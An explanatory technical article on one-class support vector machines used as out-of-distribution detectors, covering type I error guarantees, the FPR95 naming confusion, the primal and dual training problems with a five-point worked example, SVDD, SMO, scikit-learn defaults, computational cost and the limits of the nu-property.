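# One-class support vector machines as out-of-distribution detectors, and the bounds on wrongly rejected normal inputs

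## What does it mean to reject a normal input wrongly?

A one-class support vector machine, or one-class SVM, is a machine-learning method that learns from normal examples alone. It finds a region that holds most of them and flags any new input outside it. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues introduced the method in 1999. Suk and Kpotufe (2025), in *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees*, note that it is widely used on network traffic from smart devices, where unusual traffic may mean an intrusion. The method can also monitor the inputs to another machine-learning model. For example, it can warn that a picture given to an image classifier is unlike the classifier's training data. A component that does this is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector.

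A classifier needs an out-of-distribution warning because it assigns every input to one of its known categories. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier that labels a selfie as a dish. The classifier's confidence is not a reliable warning, since neural networks often assign unfamiliar inputs to a known category with high confidence. The same failure is dangerous in a self-driving car, where the usual remedy is to raise an alert and hand the decision to a person.

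An alert is mistaken if the input is normal, or in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the training data, even if it looks odd. If one road photograph in ten thousand in the training data shows thick fog, then a foggy photograph is rare but normal, and a detector that rejects it is wrong. Benchmarks often define normal inputs differently. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite for image classifiers, counts a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is among the classifier's labels. Under the definition by distribution, if all the training pictures were sharp, the blurry one is OOD and the detector is right to flag it.

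### Why the detector sees only normal data

The OOD inputs that matter are the ones nobody foresaw, and *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (2025) notes that real ones are typically not available for training, though it would be easier to train a detector on both normal and OOD inputs. Suk and Kpotufe add that an adversary may choose the OOD inputs, and that these inputs can change as the normal data change.

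Developers sometimes collect a stand-in set of outliers and train on it. Yang and colleagues report that this can improve detection considerably, though the gain depends heavily on how closely the collected outliers resemble those that appear later. A one-class SVM avoids this dependence by training without outliers, but its training data therefore carry no information about the outliers it will have to detect.

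### Two errors

Out-of-distribution detection can be treated as a hypothesis test with a sample of one. The null hypothesis is that the input comes from P₀, the distribution of normal inputs. The detector computes a score for the input and rejects this hypothesis when the score falls below a threshold, as *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) formulates the problem. The alternative hypothesis is much vaguer. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a family of distributions, any of which might have produced the input.

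Such a test can go wrong in two ways:

- The type I error is the probability that the detector rejects a new normal input.
- The type II error is the probability that the detector accepts an OOD input as normal.

A given detector has a single type I error because there is only one distribution of normal inputs, P₀. Its type II error depends on the OOD distribution, so it is undefined until that distribution is specified.

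Moving a detector's cut-off to reduce one type of error increases the other. In a one-dimensional simulation example from *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016), normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, abnormal inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation, and the detector rejects everything above a cut-off. A cut-off of 1.645 gives a type I error of 5% and a type II error of 36%. Raising the cut-off to 2.326 reduces the type I error to 1% but increases the type II error to 63%. If the abnormal inputs had mean 4 instead, the original cut-off would miss only about 1% of them, and the type I error would still be 5%.

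The standard way to settle the conflict is named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The user caps the type I error at a level α, say 5%, and then looks for the detector with the smallest type II error among those that respect the cap. Suk and Kpotufe describe this as the standard goal in work on outlier detection. The approach suits the one-class setting because normal data are enough to check the cap, though not the type II error, for which no general guarantee is possible.

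Capping the type I error also matters in practice because normal inputs usually vastly outnumber OOD ones. Suppose a detector sees 100,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are OOD, and catches 90 of those. With a type I error of 5%, it also rejects 4,995 normal inputs. Fewer than one alert in fifty is then correct, and people soon stop reading alerts that are wrong so often.

### The trap in "false positive"

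In everyday speech a false positive is a false alarm, which would make it a type I error. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term that way. Much of the OOD literature uses it the opposite way. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an early and influential paper, counted normal images as the "positive" class, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts as normal.

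The confusion is most harmful in FPR95 (or FPR@95), the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, which benchmarks report constantly. If normal inputs are the positives, the threshold accepts 95% of them, which fixes the type I error at 5%, and FPR95 is the type II error. If OOD inputs are the positives, the type II error is fixed at 5% and FPR95 is the type I error. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) counted normal inputs as positive. Its successor, OpenOOD v1.5, counts OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR@95, taken literally, is a type I error. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, also reports the share of clean inputs that set off an alarm. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another but switch between the two readings without explanation.

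| | Normal inputs count as positive | OOD inputs count as positive |
|---|---|---|
| What the threshold fixes | Type I error at 5% | Type II error at 5% |
| What FPR95 measures | Type II error | Type I error |
| Examples | *OpenOOD*, Rozumnyi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, *OOD-RL-Bench* |

The reading with normal inputs as positives is more useful for the Neyman–Pearson aim, because the share of OOD inputs missed can vary widely even when the type I error is fixed. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on one strong image classifier and selected the best detector for each of 15 sets of OOD images. The threshold always accepted 95% of the normal images, which fixed the type I error at 5%. The best detector missed 1.2% of the OOD images in a set of plant photographs, but 65.0% in their own set, which consists of pictures that had been mislabelled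 and included among the normal ones.

### A score built from similarities

If the user knew the probability densities of both the normal and the OOD inputs, the best score would be the ratio of the two. Paplhám and colleagues recall the classical proof, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that no other score detects more OOD inputs at a given type I error. A one-class SVM is given neither density, and instead scores a new input by its similarity to the training points in a feature space.

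A feature space represents the same data in different coordinates, chosen so that a simple boundary can separate normal inputs from abnormal ones. For example, a sensor might read between −1 and 1 normally, and −3 or 3 when there is a fault. No single threshold on the number line separates the normal readings from both faults. But if each reading x is represented by the pair (x, x²), normal readings have a second coordinate of at most 1 and faults have 9, so a straight line at height 4 separates them. The pairs are points in the feature space, and the rule that turns x into its pair is the feature map, written φ.

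Useful feature spaces can have enormously many coordinates, even infinitely many. A kernel makes them manageable. It is a function k(x, y) that gives the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y), a measure of how far the two point the same way, directly from x and y. A method that needs only inner products never has to write out φ(x) at all. The usual choice for one-class SVMs is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

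Here ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance between the two inputs, and σ is the kernel width. Two identical inputs have similarity 1. At a distance of σ the similarity is 0.61, at 2σ it is 0.14, and at 3σ it is 0.01. The width therefore sets how close inputs must be to count as similar. Inputs 3 units apart have similarity 0.01 when σ is 1 and 0.96 when σ is 10. Since k(x, x) is always 1, every φ(x) lies on the unit sphere around the origin of the feature space. Training a one-class SVM means looking for a flat boundary that separates the data on this sphere from the origin.

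### What a guarantee is a guarantee about

Nobody can observe the type I error directly, because P₀ is unknown. Any guarantee about future inputs must therefore be inferred from the n training points. Nearly all such guarantees assume that the training points and the new normal inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Draws are independent if knowing one does not help to predict another. Consecutive video frames from a single drive badly violate this assumption because each frame nearly repeats the one before, so ten thousand of them may carry no more information than a few hundred independent frames. The assumption that the distribution stays the same fails once the camera ages or the season changes.

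Even when the assumption holds, the type I error depends on the training sample, because a different sample would have produced a different detector. Papers throughout this literature therefore state that their bounds hold "with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample". If a thousand laboratories each drew their own n points from P₀ and trained their own detector, a bound with δ = 0.05 would fail for at most 50 of them on average. No laboratory could tell from its training data alone whether the bound failed for its detector. The value δ limits the probability of drawing a training sample for which the bound fails. It is separate from the type I error, which is the probability that the trained detector rejects the next normal input.

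So a sentence like "the detector rejects 5% of normal data" can carry any of three meanings.

A claimed 5% rejection rate may refer to the training rejection rate, meaning that the trained detector rejects 5% of the n training points. Anyone can verify this by counting, and the count involves no new inputs.

A 5% bound on type I error may apply only to the average over all the training sets that might have been drawn, so an individual detector can exceed 5%. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives this kind of guarantee for a test for harmful shifts in data, although the test judges batches of inputs rather than single ones. The guarantee requires only that the calibration batches and the new batch be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

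A bound on the type I error can also apply to the particular detector in use, guaranteeing with probability at least 1 − δ that its type I error is at most, say, 5%. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) bounds the type I error of an OOD detector in this form. The probability is over draws of the calibration data, which are normal data used to set the threshold.

Tong and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a detector that rejects at most 5% of the normal points in its sample also has, with high probability, a true type I error below 5%. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each from the two bell curves, with about half of the points normal. For each data set, they chose the lowest cut-off that rejected no more than 5% of the normal points. Only about half of the resulting 1,000 detectors had a true type I error below 5%. Cross-validation, which splits the normal points into five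 parts and averages the error over them, did no better.

The formula that Tong and colleagues derive for such cut-offs makes it possible to put numbers on all three statements. Suppose the score is already fixed and 500 normal points serve only to place the threshold:

| Points rejected out of 500 | Mean type I error over repeated samples | Chance that the type I error exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.2% | 55% |
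| 24 | 5.0% | 47% |
| 16 | 3.4% | 3.4% |

Rejecting 25 points gives an observed rejection rate of exactly 5%. Rejecting 24 brings the average rejection rate on new normal inputs just under 5%, but nearly half of all samples still produce a detector that exceeds 5%. To be 95% confident that a particular detector stays within the limit, the user can reject at most 16 points. These figures are too optimistic for a one-class SVM evaluated on its own training data, because the same points determine both the region and the threshold, so the training rejection rate can understate the true rate even more.

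A bound on the average type I error can be converted into one that holds with a stated confidence, and vice versa, but the result is looser. If the average type I error is 1%, then a particular detector's error is only guaranteed to be below 20% with 95% confidence. This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its mean. Conversely, if a detector's error is at most 5% with 95% confidence, the average error is at most 9.75%, because the detector might reject every normal input in the remaining 5% of cases.

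Whether the average rate of wrongly rejected normal inputs is useful depends on how many detectors a user has. A manufacturer that trains a separate detector for each of several thousand machines, each on its own data, can plan its staffing around the average, because the detectors with high rates and those with low rates largely cancel out. The average is little help to a hospital with a single detector on a single scanner, because that detector's rate may be far from the average.

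## How is a one-class SVM trained to enclose normal data?

Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, aim to find a "simple" region that a new normal input falls outside with a probability chosen in advance. They keep the region simple by bounding it with a single flat surface in feature space, so training means choosing a vector w and a threshold ρ. The detector scores an input x by the inner product ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ and rejects x if the score is below ρ.

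Five points on the unit circle, at angles of −10°, 0°, 10°, 20° and 80°, are enough to show the whole procedure. The kernel is linear, k(x, y) = ⟨x, y⟩, so the feature space is the plane itself and the similarity of two points is the cosine of the angle between them. The first four points lie close together, and the one at 80° lies apart from them.

### The largest margin

In the simplest version of the method, all the training points must lie on the far side of the boundary from the origin. Many boundaries satisfy this, and the method chooses the one farthest from the origin, at a distance ρ/‖w‖, which is the margin. On a circle or sphere, moving the boundary outwards shrinks the piece that it cuts off. The largest margin therefore gives the smallest such piece, or cap, that still holds all the data. The problem to solve is:

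minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ
subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ for every training point xᵢ

Minimising this objective maximises the margin. For a fixed direction of w, the margin m is the smallest distance from the origin to any training point, measured along that direction. If w has length s, then ρ can be at most sm, and at that value the objective is ½s² − sm. Its lowest value is −½m², at s = m, so the best direction is the one with the largest margin.

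For the five points, the best direction is 35°, halfway between the two outermost points. The margin is cos 45°, or 0.71, and the detector accepts everything from −10° to 80°. Without the straggler, the accepted arc would be 30° wide instead of 90°.

The method needs the data to lie on one side of the origin in feature space. With a Gaussian kernel they always do, because every similarity is positive, so any two points in feature space are less than 90° apart. Suk and Kpotufe show that the margin without slack is at least the smallest similarity between any two normal inputs. With a linear kernel, the data may surround the origin. For example, training on sensor readings spread evenly between −1 and 1 gives w = 0 and ρ = 0, so the detector accepts every input.

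### Slack for the stragglers

To limit the influence of stragglers, Schölkopf and colleagues let training points fall short of the threshold at a price. Each point gets a slack variable ξᵢ, the amount by which its score falls below ρ, and the problem becomes:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ
subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

In this primal problem, the user sets ν between 0 and 1, and a smaller ν penalizes points left outside more heavily. With w held fixed, raising ρ by a small amount lowers the −ρ term by that amount and adds 1/(νn) times that amount to the slack penalty for each training point below the threshold. Raising ρ therefore reduces the objective only while fewer than νn training points lie below it, which ties ν to the training rejection rate.

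With ν = 0.5 and five points, the penalty is 1/2.5 = 0.4 per unit of slack. The solution is w ≈ (0.663, 0.324) and ρ ≈ 0.663. The vector w points at 26°, the margin grows from 0.71 to 0.90, and the accepted arc shrinks to between 0° and about 52°. The detector now rejects the training points at −10° and 80°.

The new region is smaller but still fits the data poorly. It accepts an input at 50°, which is 30° from the nearest training point, but rejects the training point at −10°, which has a neighbour only 10° away. Slack has reduced but not removed the straggler's effect on w, and with a linear kernel the region can only be a single arc centred on w. A Gaussian kernel with a small width can follow the data more closely.

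### From the primal to the dual

With a Gaussian kernel w has infinitely many coordinates, so no computer can search for it directly. The standard way round this is to attach a non-negative multiplier to each constraint, αᵢ for the one on the score and βᵢ for the one on the slack, and to combine everything into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L = ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − Σᵢ αᵢ(⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ − ρ + ξᵢ) − Σᵢ βᵢξᵢ

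At the solution, the derivatives of L with respect to w, ρ and each ξᵢ are zero. This gives three conditions:

- w = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ), so w is a weighted sum of the training points.
- Σᵢ αᵢ = 1, so the weighted sum is a weighted average.
- αᵢ + βᵢ = 1/(νn). Since βᵢ cannot be negative, no weight αᵢ can exceed 1/(νn).

Putting these back into L removes w, ρ and the slack variables. What remains is the dual problem, which involves only the weights:

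minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)
subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) for every i, and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

The double sum equals ‖w‖². The dual therefore asks for the weighted average of the training points that lies nearest the origin, when no point may weigh more than the cap of 1/(νn). The data enter only through the kernel, and the same is true of the finished detector:

f(x) = sign(Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ)

The detector accepts x when the value is +1 and rejects it when the value is −1. The score is a weighted average of the similarities between x and the training points.

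In the example, the solution without slack is the weighted average nearest the origin, which puts half the weight on the point at −10° and half on the point at 80°. The cap of 0.4 per point rules this out, so those two points get 0.4 each and the remaining 0.2 goes to the point at 0°.

The weights also show where each training point lies. At the solution, each multiplier is zero unless its constraint holds with equality. A point with weight zero has βᵢ = 1/(νn), so its slack is zero. A point with positive weight has a score of exactly ρ − ξᵢ, and its slack can be positive only if its weight is at the cap.

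| Weight αᵢ | Where the point lies | Points in the example, with their scores (ρ = 0.663) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Inside the region, or on its boundary | 10° (0.710), 20° (0.734) |
| Between zero and the cap | Exactly on the boundary | 0° (0.663) |
| At the cap | Outside the region, or on its boundary | −10° (0.597), 80° (0.435) |

The training points with non-zero weight are the support vectors. They are the least typical points, and the most typical ones do not directly affect the result. Removing the points at 10° and 20° while keeping the cap at 0.4 would not change the detector.

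### Recovering the threshold

Solving the dual gives the weights but not ρ. Any training point whose weight is strictly between zero and the cap lies on the boundary, so its score is ρ. In the example, only the point at 0° qualifies, and its score is 0.663. In larger problems several points usually qualify, and their computed scores differ slightly because of numerical error. LIBSVM, a software library for support vector machines, averages these scores, according to Chang, Lee and Lin in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*.

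When every weight is either zero or at the cap, the optimal threshold is not unique. It can be any value from the highest score among the points at the cap to the lowest score among the points with weight zero. Chang and colleagues prove the equivalent result for the related method described below, and LIBSVM uses the midpoint of the interval.

This can change which inputs the detector rejects. If ν is 0.4 in the example, the cap is 0.5, and the points at −10° and 80° each get half the weight. Every ρ between 0.500 and 0.579 is then optimal. The lowest value accepts all five training points, while the midpoint, 0.540, rejects two of them. Two correct programs could therefore give training rejection rates of 0% and 40% on the same problem. The interval is normally tiny with thousands of points, but the case arises in practice.

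*Predictive Maintenance at the Edge* (2026) describes a one-class SVM that monitors machinery and is small enough to run on a microcontroller. Each training point summarises one second of signal from a healthy machine. The detector gives 32 of the 320 training points the same weight and the others none, so ρ can't be calculated from a point with a weight in between. The developers instead tune the threshold on data from artificial faults. This works, but the detector no longer learns from normal data alone, and the threshold's reliability depends on how closely the artificial faults resemble real ones.

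### A ball instead of a plane

David Tax and Robert Duin took a different route to the same kind of detector. Their method, support vector data description (SVDD), looks for the smallest ball around the data in feature space, with centre a and radius R:

minimise R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ
subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

Here C is the price of leaving points outside the ball, and the detector rejects any input that lies farther than R from the centre. The dual problem is to maximise

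Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

with weights between 0 and C that sum to 1. The centre of the ball is a = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ).

With a Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) is 1 for every input, so the first sum is always 1 and has no effect on which weights are best. Maximising the rest means minimising the double sum, as in the one-class SVM. If C = 1/(νn), the constraints match too, so the two methods find the same weights and the centre a is the vector w. The rejection rules also agree. The squared distance from φ(x) to the centre is 1 − 2⟨w, φ(x)⟩ + ‖w‖², which exceeds R² exactly when the score is below ρ, provided that

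R² = 1 + ‖w‖² − 2ρ

The five points satisfy the same condition because each has length 1. The ball is a disc centered at (0.663, 0.324) with radius 0.47, and its edge crosses the unit circle at 0° and 52°, where the one-class SVM has its boundary. The boundaries match because a ball and a flat surface both cut a cap out of a sphere.

The one-class SVM and SVDD differ when k(x, x) varies between inputs, as it does for a linear kernel on vectors of different norms. For example, SVDD can put an interval around sensor readings between −1 and 1, for which the one-class SVM with a linear kernel returned an empty answer.

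Chang and colleagues found gaps in earlier derivations of the dual of SVDD. The problem as Tax and Duin wrote it is not convex in R, so a solver may in principle stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. Treating R² as the variable removes this difficulty. Users of their software also ran into a second fault. If C is less than 1/n, the dual has no solution, because n weights of at most C cannot add up to 1. The original problem still has a solution, but it is useless because the radius is zero and the detector rejects every input that does not coincide with the centre. In the one-class SVM, C below 1/n corresponds to ν above 1, which the method does not allow. Chang and colleagues also prove that every C above 1 gives the same result as forbidding slack. With a Gaussian kernel, any ν below 1/n therefore produces the detector without slack.

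### Solving the dual two weights at a time

The dual is a quadratic programming problem, which general-purpose software can solve when n is small. For larger n, Schölkopf and colleagues use sequential minimal optimisation (SMO), which their co-author John Platt had developed for ordinary support vector machines. SMO adjusts two weights at a time, the fewest possible, since changing only one would break the rule that they sum to 1.

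Suppose that a step moves an amount t of weight from point j to point i. With sᵢ and sⱼ as the current scores of the two points, the objective changes by

t(sᵢ − sⱼ) + ½t²(k(xᵢ, xᵢ) + k(xⱼ, xⱼ) − 2k(xᵢ, xⱼ))

This is a parabola in t, so its lowest point has a simple formula:

t = (sⱼ − sᵢ) / (k(xᵢ, xᵢ) + k(xⱼ, xⱼ) − 2k(xᵢ, xⱼ))

If this t would push a weight below zero or above the cap, the solver stops at the limit. A natural choice is to move weight from the highest-scoring point whose weight is above zero to the lowest-scoring point whose weight is below the cap.

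Starting from arbitrary weights that respect the cap, the five-point example takes two steps:

| | −10° | 0° | 10° | 20° | 80° | Objective ½‖w‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.492 |
| After step 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.283 |
| After step 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.273 |

At the start, the point at 0° has the highest score, 0.991, and the one at 80° has the lowest, 0.138. The formula gives t = 0.52, but the point at 0° has a weight of only 0.4, so only 0.4 moves to the point at 80°. In the second step, weight moves from 10° to 0°, and the limit again caps the transfer, this time at 0.2. After that, no transfer lowers the objective. Because the problem is convex, the solver has found the global minimum, and the starting weights do not matter.

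### The default settings

Many users first encounter the method through *OneClassSVM* in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. *OneClassSVM* runs on LIBSVM and by default uses a Gaussian kernel and ν = 0.5. That value of ν suits few monitoring tasks because it leaves close to half of a large training set outside the region. A user who wants to reject about 5% of normal inputs has to lower ν.

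The library sets the default kernel width from the data. It writes the Gaussian kernel as exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), so γ is 1/(2σ²), and sets γ to 1 divided by the product of the number of features and the variance of the data. If every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, two random training points typically have a similarity of about exp(−2), or 0.14, regardless of the number of features. This default is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't adjust for the number of clusters in the data.

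A small example in the documentation shows the effect of ν = 0.5. The training data are the numbers 0, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 1, and γ is 1. The trained detector rejects 0 and 1, and accepts only the stretch from 0.44 to about 0.51. Anyone who checks such output against the formulas above will find two discrepancies:

- The weights in this example are 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 1. They sum to νn = 2.5 instead of 1, so the scores and the threshold are also 2.5 times as large. The detector's decisions are unaffected.
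- The documentation describes the output of the decision function as a signed distance to the boundary, but it is the score minus the threshold. To get the distance in feature space, the user must divide by ‖w‖, which is 2.13 here.

The default ν of 0.5 also keeps the score close to a kernel density estimate, a standard estimate of how densely the data lie around a point. At ν = 1, the cap is 1/n, so every training point has weight 1/n and the score is the average similarity to the training data, which is a kernel density estimate up to a constant factor. At ν = 0.5, no weight can exceed 2/n, so the score still averages over at least half of the training points.

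In a paper on replacing a one-class SVM with many detectors trained on one point each, Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2026) compared the one-class SVM's score with the plain average similarity on 27 data sets, using scikit-learn's defaults. They measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a random normal input scores higher than a random abnormal one. Guessing gives 50%. With the larger class of each data set as the normal one, the one-class SVM averaged 61.4% and the plain average similarity 60.2%. With the smaller class as normal, they averaged 76.2% and 75.2%. At the default setting, the optimisation therefore improved the AUROC by only about one percentage point. The choice of kernel mattered far more. A linear kernel averaged 47.1% with the larger class as normal, which is worse than guessing. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it doesn't measure how many normal inputs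 either detector would reject.

### What training and scoring cost

The dual involves the similarity of every pair of training points, so its size grows with the square of n. Suk and Kpotufe say that solving it takes time on the order of n³ in the worst case. SMO is usually faster, but even checking whether a solution is optimal takes time proportional to n² times the number of features. SMO mainly saves memory, because it can compute similarities as needed instead of storing all n². For 86,672 training points, storing them all would take about 60 gigabytes, while scikit-learn reserves 200 megabytes for them by default.

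Scoring a new input requires computing its similarity to every support vector, so more support vectors make scoring slower and the stored detector larger. *SMT-AD* (2026), a paper on a competing anomaly detector, counts NL + N + 1 stored numbers for N support vectors with L features each, with NL for the vectors, N for their weights and 1 for the threshold. A large ν requires many support vectors, because weights of at most 1/(νn) can sum to 1 only if at least νn of them are non-zero.

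Hayashi and colleagues timed the method on a protein data set with 86,672 training points of 74 features each. With ν = 0.5, at least 43,336 of the points must be support vectors, which take up about 25 megabytes. The saved detector was 25 megabytes, half the size of the training data. Training took nearly eight minutes, and scoring took about 2.6 milliseconds per input. On a smaller data set, with 20,279 training points of 300 features each, training took 58 seconds. Adjusted for the number of features, training on the larger set took about 33 times as long with 4.3 times as many points, which is between quadratic and cubic growth. This fits the theory, though two data sets are not enough to establish a growth rate.

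The same experiment included several shortcuts, and they differ in which of the two costs they reduce:

| Method, on the protein data | Training on 86,672 points | Scoring 58,301 inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 7 min 57 s | 2 min 31 s | 86.1% |
| Separate one-class SVMs on batches of 1,000 points, scores combined | 1.95 s | 1 min 46 s | 86.1% |
| 200 atypical points with equal weights | 0.27 s | 1.47 s | 68.1% |
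| Linear one-class SVM | 0.10 s | 0.07 s | 17.6% |

Splitting the data into batches almost eliminates the training time, because solving many small quadratic problems takes much less computation than solving one large one. It barely reduces scoring time, since about half of the training points remain support vectors. Hayashi and colleagues' proposal reduces both. It skips the optimisation, picks the 200 training points least similar to the mean of the data, and scores a new input by adding up its similarities to them. Its average AUROC over all 27 data sets was close to that of the one-class SVM, but it did much worse on some of them. Its AUROC was 18 percentage points lower on the protein data, and on a set of handwritten digits, with the smaller class as normal, it was 40.2%, compared with 99.0% for the one-class SVM.

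The linear version is the fastest because it learns w directly, from a few points at a time, and never compares pairs of training points. scikit-learn implements it as *SGDOneClassSVM*, and the documentation recommends it over the kernel version for training sets of more than about 10,000 points. Using it without a substitute for the kernel can lead to results like the AUROC of 17.6%, where abnormal proteins usually scored higher than normal ones. scikit-learn therefore pairs the linear solver with an approximation of the Gaussian kernel, such as random Fourier features, which gives each input a finite list of coordinates whose inner products approximate the kernel's values.

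## Does the setting ν fix how often normal inputs are rejected?

A user who wants to reject 5% of normal inputs will naturally set ν to 0.05. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999) gave ν this purpose in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010) go further in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, writing that the one-class SVM "can guarantee the type I error".

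The scikit-learn documentation describes ν more narrowly, as a bound on the share of training errors, which is the training rejection rate. *Single Class Universum-SVM* (2019) adds that ν controls the rejection rate on future normal inputs only "indirectly". Only these narrower descriptions are accurate for a finite training set. With ν at 5%, the training rejection rate cannot exceed 5%, but a badly chosen kernel width can still raise the type I error to 100%.

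### The ν-property

The result behind the setting is called the ν-property and has three parts:

- The training rejection rate is at most ν.
- The share of training points that are support vectors is at least ν.
- With a fixed, suitable kernel and continuous data, both shares tend to ν as n grows.

The first two parts follow from the optimality condition for ρ, which is that the weights sum to 1. Every rejected training point has the maximum weight, 1/(νn), so r rejected points have a total weight of r/(νn). This total cannot exceed 1, so r is at most νn. No support vector can have more than the maximum weight, so at least νn support vectors are needed for the weights to sum to 1. Dividing both bounds by n expresses them as shares of the training set.

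In the five-point example, ν is 0.5 and νn is 2.5, so no point can have a weight above 1/2.5 = 0.4. The two rejected points, at −10° and 80°, each have this maximum weight. The weights must sum to 1, but three rejected points would bring the total to 1.2, and two support vectors alone could bring it only to 0.8. The detector rejects two of the five points (40%) and has three support vectors (60%), so ν, at 50%, lies between the two fractions.

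Schölkopf, Bartlett and colleagues had already proved the same three-part property for support vector regression, where the "errors" are training points outside a tube around the fitted curve.

The third part depends on how many support vectors lie exactly on the boundary, because these account for the whole difference between the two shares. For any boundary fixed in advance, continuous data fall exactly on it with probability zero. Training makes the boundary pass through some of the points, but with a fixed kernel their share of n shrinks to zero as n grows. *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort, 2015) lists the conditions: the data have a probability density, ρ is positive, and the kernel is analytic (smooth enough to equal its own power series) and not constant. The Gaussian kernel meets both kernel conditions.

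The condition on ρ excludes cases like the linear kernel on sensor readings spread evenly between −1 and 1, where ρ was 0. In that case, for any ν below 1, the training rejection rate stays at 0% however many readings there are, instead of approaching ν.

### The same condition for all normal data

The third part suggests what would happen if the detector could train on the whole distribution P₀ instead of a sample. The average slack over the training points would become an expected value, and the objective would be

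½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/ν) E[(ρ − ⟨w, φ(x)⟩)₊]

where (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. Suk and Kpotufe analyse this objective by looking at its slope as the threshold moves. Raising ρ by a tiny amount h gains h from the −ρ term and costs h·P(score ≤ ρ)/ν in expected slack. Lowering ρ by h costs h and saves h·P(score < ρ)/ν. At the optimum neither move helps, so

P(score < ρ) ≤ ν ≤ P(score ≤ ρ)

The left-hand side is the type I error. If the scores are continuous, no score equals ρ with positive probability, the two sides coincide, and the type I error is exactly ν. Suk and Kpotufe's proof for this objective concludes that the error is strictly below ν, which is slightly too strong. The strict inequality does hold for the variant that they propose, which minimises

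½‖w‖² + ½ρ² − νρ + E[(ρ − ⟨w, φ(x)⟩)₊]

The extra ρ² term moves the balance point, and with continuous scores the type I error is ν − ρ, which lies between ν/2 and ν. Given unlimited data, a user of the variant who sets ν to 5% would therefore reject between 2.5% and 5% of normal inputs.

When data take only a few values, as counts or categories can, ν may be only a loose upper limit on the type I error, even with unlimited data. Suppose a sensor reads 0 in 90% of normal cases and 1 in the other 10%, and the kernel is Gaussian. At ν = 5%, each value gets half the weight, both lie on the boundary, and the type I error is 0%. At ν = 30%, the readings of 1 can carry at most a third of the weight (0.1/0.3), so the detector rejects them and the type I error is 10%.

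### Why the condition fails for new inputs

A real detector is fitted by solving the problem on n training points, so the condition holds for shares of those points. Because the same points also determine the score, the share of new inputs rejected can differ from ν for reasons other than the sampling error discussed earlier. Sampling error would be the only reason if the score had been fixed before the sample was drawn.

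Each training point has similarity 1 to itself, so it contributes αᵢ to its own score. In the five-point example, the point at −10° scores 0.597, of which 0.4 comes from itself. A new input has no weight, so its score comes only from its similarities to other inputs. Training points therefore tend to score higher than new inputs from the same distribution. The cap on αᵢ limits this advantage to at most 1/(νn), which is 0.02 for 1,000 points and ν = 5%.

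Whether 0.02 matters depends on the kernel width. If a typical point is similar to many others, its score is much larger than 0.02 and the advantage is minor. With a narrow kernel, the advantage can be almost the entire score. Suppose that all training points are distinct and ν is below 1, and let σ shrink towards zero with n fixed:

1. The similarity between any two different points goes to zero, so the dual objective becomes half the sum of the squared weights, ½Σᵢ αᵢ².
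2. The smallest sum of squares for weights that add up to 1 comes from equal weights of 1/n. The cap allows this, since 1/n is below 1/(νn).
3. Every training point now scores 1/n, all of it from itself. Every weight is strictly between zero and the cap, so every training point lies on the boundary and ρ is 1/n.
4. A new input that coincides with no training point has a score close to zero, which is below ρ, so the detector rejects it.

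In this limit, the detector accepts all its training points but rejects every new normal input. The ν-property still holds, because the training rejection rate is 0%, which is below any ν, and the share of support vectors is 100%, which is above it. A user who checks only the training rejection rate would therefore miss the failure.

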